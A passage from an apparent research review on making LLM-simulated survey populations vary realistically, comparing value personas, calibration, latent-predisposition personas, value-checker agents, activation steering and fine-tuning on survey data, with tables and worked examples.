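A little randomness is enough to make simulated answers more varied. It is much harder to make simulated people differ in lasting ways, so that each one answers similarly when asked again and holds a believable combination of views. Researchers have tried rewriting the prompt, correcting the answers afterwards and changing the model itself. Each approach can bring the spread of answers closer to the human level, but often much of the added variation is random.

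### Personas built from real people's values

The smallest change is a better prompt. Mixing single-value prompts in human proportions produces only ten kinds of person, so *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* bases its personas on real respondents. Abels and colleagues had a model turn each possible answer to the ten World Values Survey items behind the cultural map into a sentence beginning with "You", and combined each respondent's ten sentences into a persona. To simulate Moldova, they sampled Moldovan respondents, gave the model each persona in turn and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each answer.

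Abels and colleagues told the model writing the sentences to word them so that they would not suggest unwarranted conclusions. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not imply that the person is conservative about everything. The errors were larger without this instruction.

They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4, on 35 other WVS questions in ten countries. Nine of the countries lie at the edges of the cultural map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. The table shows the gap between the simulated and real country averages, as a percentage of the answer scale, averaged over the models.

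| Prompt | All ten countries | United Kingdom | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person, no country | 16.4 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| A typical person from the country | 15.4 | 11.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| Demographics | 13.8 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Values | 10.8 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 12.5 |

Abels and colleagues report that value personas help most for countries that are poorly represented in models' training data. This is true compared with a prompt that names no country, where the personas cut the error by 8.9 points for Ghana and 3.8 for the United Kingdom. Compared with a prompt that names the country, they cut it most for Iceland (6.0 points, compared with 5.3 for Ghana), but part of Iceland's gain only reversed the error that naming the country had added.

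Some improvement was to be expected, since the personas contain real Ghanaians' answers and some of the test questions are similar to the ten items. For example, someone who signs petitions is more likely to join a boycott, and someone who considers God very important is more likely to attend services. Comparing the language model with a conventional statistical model given the same ten answers would show how much the language model adds.

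Value personas produced more varied answers than country prompts did, but the variance was still well below the human level. Abels and colleagues also warn that better country averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Their second step changes the answers and leaves the prompt alone. The usual way to spread answers out is to raise the temperature, which makes a model's less likely answers more likely. On an ordered scale, this also tends to pull the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction that restores the average:

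new probability of answer r ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(βr)

T is the temperature, and β is the number that brings the mean back to its old value. The sign ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities for one persona on a five-point scale.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 3.68 | 0.70 |
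| Temperature of 2 | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.228 | 0.395 | 0.161 | 3.43 | 1.29 |
| Reweighted with β = 0.21 | 0.042 | 0.104 | 0.203 | 0.433 | 0.218 | 3.68 | 1.11 |

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability. This nearly doubles the variance but lowers the mean by a quarter of a point. Multiplying the results by exp(0.21r) then shifts probability towards the higher answers and returns the mean to 3.68. The final variance is 1.11, up from the original 0.70.

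Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question using the human answers to all the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones, but the errors in the country averages stayed the same by design.

This correction cannot show which person holds which view. As with groups, part of the variance in a simulated population lies between personas and part within them. The correction leaves every persona's mean unchanged, so all the added variance falls within personas. Suppose a second persona is the mirror image of the first, with a mean of 2.32. Each mean is 0.68 from the middle, so the variance between personas is 0.46. Before the correction, the total variance is 0.46 + 0.70 = 1.16, and 40% of it is between personas. After the correction, the total is 1.57, and 29% of it is between personas. If the personas answered the same question twice, the correction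 would lower the correlation between their first and second answers from 0.40 to 0.29.

Researchers can also ask the model for the whole distribution at once. Özkan's *Distribution-First Population Simulation* tested this with three models and data from Turkey. The standard deviation of the answers rose from 40–56% of the human level to 126–137%, so the answers now varied too much. A mean-preserving correction of the same kind brought it down to 111% and slightly improved the match with the human distribution. Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 left the spread at about half the human level. Özkan explains that the missing variation is between personas, whereas temperature only adds variation within each persona's answers.

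A model asked for a distribution may reproduce it from its training data. When Özkan asked a model for the result of a past Turkish election, changing only 5% of the votes in its answer would have made it match the official result, which was public before the model's training cutoff. When simulated voters chose one by one, the largest party received 88.0% of the vote instead of its actual 42.6%. The voters' profiles left out party preference, and supporters of two ideologically distinct parties had nearly the same values.

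With enough human answers, a researcher can train a separate program to correct the model's answers. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) ask the model the same question several times and give all its answers to a small neural network, along with the question and the person's profile. They train the network on real answers to predict what the person is likely to say. Asking several times helps because the variation among the answers shows how undecided the model is.

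This cut the error in predicting individuals' answers by 24% on the Twin-2K-500 data and by 27% on a set of American opinion polls, compared with the uncorrected model. These figures do not show how much the network learned from the language model and how much it learned from the human answers. A program that minimises squared error also learns to give best guesses, which vary less than people's answers do. Jiang and Liu nevertheless report that their correction produced distributions closer to the human ones than the other corrections they tried.

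### Random variation or lasting differences?

The most direct test of added variation is to ask the simulated people the same questions again. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) applies this test to three American surveys. In one, 622 people answered 14 questions on subjects such as climate change, taxes and care for veterans, and most answered again ten days later.

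With ordinary demographic personas, the models' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. The strongest model in the study, GPT-6.1-Sol, did worst, and its answers within each party had only 41% of the human standard deviation. More capable models have therefore not solved the problem.

The usual remedies (a higher temperature, an instruction to avoid following a single party line, and life stories) all weakened the excess correlations in Qwen3.8-27B, but mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. The personas' consistency fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Real people moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases over ten days, while these personas did so in 15% to 18%. A researcher who surveyed the personas twice would see random variation that looked like changes of opinion.

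Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona three lasting characteristics, drawn at random:

- how closely the person follows politics
- how important each of six values is to the person (tradition, self-direction, security, benevolence, achievement and universalism)
- on which issues the person is more liberal or more conservative than others with similar politics

People who follow politics closely tend to have more consistent ideologies, so the personas who follow it least are the ones who deviate from their party most often. Bang and colleagues then made each persona's answers more consistent and adjusted the totals to match real survey results, overall or within each party.

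Each method's score is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the simulated and human correlations for every pair of questions. On the 14-question survey, two samples of real people differed by 1.10. With consistency set at 90% of the human level, the new personas in Qwen scored 1.65 and the best alternative scored 2.15. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 0.17 and 0.23 per pair of questions. The new personas also did best in the other five combinations of survey and open model.

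Values contributed little to this success. Without them, the error rose from 1.68 to 1.78 in Qwen but fell from 1.84 to 1.74 in Gemma 4 26B. Removing the deviations on particular issues raised the error more, to 1.85 in Qwen and 2.36 in Gemma. However, this is not a strong test of value profiles, because the researchers drew the six values independently. A persona was as likely to combine tradition with self-direction as with security, but these combinations are not equally common in people.

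The researcher must already have survey results to use this method, because it adjusts the answers to match real totals for the same questions. On one survey, results from an earlier wave also worked. The personas could help a researcher study how opinions combine in a population, but they are not digital twins of real people, because the lasting differences are random.

GPT-6.1-Sol gained less from the new personas. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the totals within each party, the personas gave a larger error (2.22) than a plain instruction to hold mixed views (1.91). The model applied each stated deviation to every question on the subject, which made its answers on that subject too alike.

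### Checking actions against values

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* describes a system that simulates behaviour instead of survey answers. Its data are 1.1 million records from 15,571 users of three services: reviews on Yelp, comments on Reddit, and visits to places recorded by Foursquare. The system works in four steps:

1. GPV, the tool that infers values from text, scores each user on Schwartz's ten values.
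2. Qwen 2.5 7B learns from the records to act as a user with given values would in a given situation.
3. In a new situation, the trained model proposes several actions.
4. A separate program, the checker, scores how well each action fits the values that matter in that situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

The checker was trained on the same records. For each situation, the trained model produced five proposals, and the checker learned to prefer those closest in wording to what the user had actually written or done. Its preferences are therefore based on human behaviour rather than on how a language model would portray an ambitious person.

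The researchers tested the system on the 10% of users they had left out of training. The table compares the spread of the agents' values with that of the real users, averaged over the ten values.

| Agent | Spread compared with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, playing the user | +10% |
| GPT-4o mini, told the user's values | +7% |
| The same, with two rounds of reasoning about values | −35% |
| The same, with four rounds | −41% |
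| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained but without the checker | +28% |
| Full system | +1% |

Longer reasoning made the simulated population less varied and pushed its average values towards the extremes. In each round, the agent proposed new actions and kept the one it judged most consistent with its values, so it probably drifted towards the most typical action for those values. Training alone left too much variation, which suggests the checker did most of the correcting.

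The main results report these percentages as differences in variance, but the detailed results report the same figures for standard deviations. If they are standard deviations, reasoning cut the variance by about 58% to 65%. Large errors also cancel out in the averages. GPT-4o mini's role-play had 110% of the human spread on average, but 36% for power and 251% for achievement. The full system's +1% could hide similar differences.

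GPV also supplied the value scores in both the training data and the final test. If its scores are consistently wrong in the same way, the system could learn those errors and still do well on the test. The prompted agents used GPT-4o mini while the full system used Qwen, so differences in their results may come from the model as well as the method.

The behavioural results don't depend on GPV in this way. The full system predicted a review's star rating correctly 47% of the time, compared with 43% for the trained model without the checker. It correctly predicted the kind of place a person would visit next 32% of the time, compared with 23% for the trained model without the checker and at most 5% for any prompted agent. Most of the improvement in predicting individuals therefore came from training on real behaviour.

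### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* that a persona prompt loses influence as the model processes it. The models' internal activity for 500 simulated people diverged in the early and middle layers but converged again in the last layers.

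To counter this, they had the model answer questions as, for example, a divorced person, and averaged its internal activity. They then subtracted the average across all marital statuses to get a vector for being divorced. When the model later answered as a divorced respondent, they added this vector to its activity, along with random noise and vectors for the respondent's other characteristics.

The method also uses "value vectors", which Wang and colleagues trained on text in five languages (English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish and Russian), one vector per language. Each time, the program picks a language at random, translates the prompt into it and adds the matching vector. A language may carry something of a culture's outlook, but because the choice is random, the vectors have little to do with what a particular respondent values.

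They tested the method with 100 WVS respondents, 259 questions and four open models. Their measure of spread is normalised entropy, where p is the share of each answer and K is the number of options:

normalised entropy = −Σ p ln p / ln K

The entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. The table shows the difference between simulated and human entropy, so 0 is best.

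| Model | Persona prompt | Full method | Full method without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The method also brought the distributions closer to the human ones in all four models. But without the noise, it lost 38% to 54% of its improvement in spread over an ordinary persona prompt. The program draws new noise for every piece of text, so it does not give a simulated person any lasting quirks. Wang and colleagues did not report whether their simulated respondents would give the same answers twice, and Bang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they would.

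Llama's near-perfect overall result comes partly from averaging. Its difference from people was 0.004 overall but between 0.02 and 0.06 in each of the four subject areas, so its answers must have been too varied in some areas and not varied enough in others.

PARADE, a newer method of this kind, also adds demographic information inside the model. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) shows that PARADE's answers to two WVS questions, one about competition and one about satisfaction with the political system, had a more human-like spread than those of several other methods.

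### Training on survey answers

The largest change is to retrain the model. Training on fictional characters narrowed simulated populations, so the choice of data matters. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a series of surveys by the Pew Research Center. For each question, they had the distribution of answers in 22 groups, such as people living in the South. They trained four open models to predict these distributions by minimising

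loss = Σ people's share × ln(people's share / model's probability)

where the sum covers all the answers. Like cross-entropy, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match people's answers.

They then tested the models on about 500 questions from surveys they had left out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions for two of the four models.

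| | New questions, same survey series | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before training, Llama 2 7B was hardly better than giving every answer the same probability. Suh and colleagues report an improvement of 32% to 46% on the first set of questions, although the figures in their main table give 32% to 40%. Either way, the trained models were still about three times as far from the real answers as a resample of the respondents was.

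The training also helped with groups it had not covered. For Llama 2 7B, it closed an average of 43% of the gap between prompting and the resampled respondents for new groups, compared with 47% for the 22 original groups. The model had also learned something about how groups relate. Its predictions for people with similar education became more alike, as real answers are, although the training data included only two levels of education.

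A quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement, so smaller datasets are useful too. But Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, looked specifically at variety. They measured the probability that two answers to the same question from the same demographic group match, which is the sum of the squared shares. If 70% say yes and 30% say no, it is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. They also proved a limit on how wrong this probability can be:

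|model's match probability − people's match probability| ≤ √(loss)

This is the same loss that Suh and colleagues used. A model that learns the human distribution well enough must therefore learn its variety, so collapse is not inevitable in language models.

Researchers trained four small models on data from the General Social Survey, American election surveys and the World Values Survey. Before training, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After about 3,000 training examples, the median rate of matching answers was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. The result also held for respondents whose data was not used in training.

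Very small training sets had mixed effects. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, but early in training its answers on the General Social Survey matched one another 2.2 times as often as people's did. But in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), a few examples greatly increased variety. That experiment asked for three beliefs about where security was deployed. Before this training, the model produced only 19 different combinations of beliefs in 929 simulations, while people gave 340.

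Matching this probability is not enough, since a model that reverses the 70% and the 30% also gets 0.58. Suh and colleagues and Skobelev and colleagues both assess each question separately. As Kumagae and Kaneko's test population showed, this does not test whether one person's answers fit together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) checked the correlations between survey answers under several methods of steering models, and none reproduced the human pattern.

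### What each remedy requires

The studies used different models, questions and measures, so their results don't allow a ranking. Their requirements are easier to compare.

| Remedy | Human data | Model access and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Value personas | Ten answers from each real respondent | Any model; one run per persona and question |
| Mean-preserving calibration | Results for other questions in the survey | Answer probabilities; almost no computing |
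| Lasting random differences | Results for the same questions, preferably by party | Answer probabilities for the full method; one run per persona and question |
| Separately trained correction | Individual answers for training | Any model; several runs per answer |
| Context-Value-Action | 1.1 million records of behaviour | Training of a model and a checker; several proposals per action |
| Identity injection | Demographic profiles | Access to internal activity; preparation of the vectors |
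| Training on survey answers | About 3,000 answers for a typical human spread in small models; 70,000 group results for Suh and colleagues' tests on new questions | Trainable weights; afterwards, one run gives a whole distribution |

For a new survey question, training on survey distributions is the best-supported method, because Suh and colleagues tested it on questions and groups the models had not seen. It is less suitable for a simulated society, since a distribution for a group does not specify which agent holds which view. Value personas do specify this, and the WVS has already collected the answers needed to build them, so they are a sensible place to start. Calibration can then widen the spread of a survey forecast with almost no extra work, but the randomness it adds could make agents contradict themselves in a discussion.

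A more realistic spread may not help predict the results of experiments either. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants from 62 countries. The realism of the simulated answers was only weakly related to their accuracy in predicting treatment effects. Choosing the most realistic model, prompt or population could even make those predictions worse. A researcher who wants to know which message will change people's minds should therefore choose a remedy by testing how well it predicts the results of real experiments.
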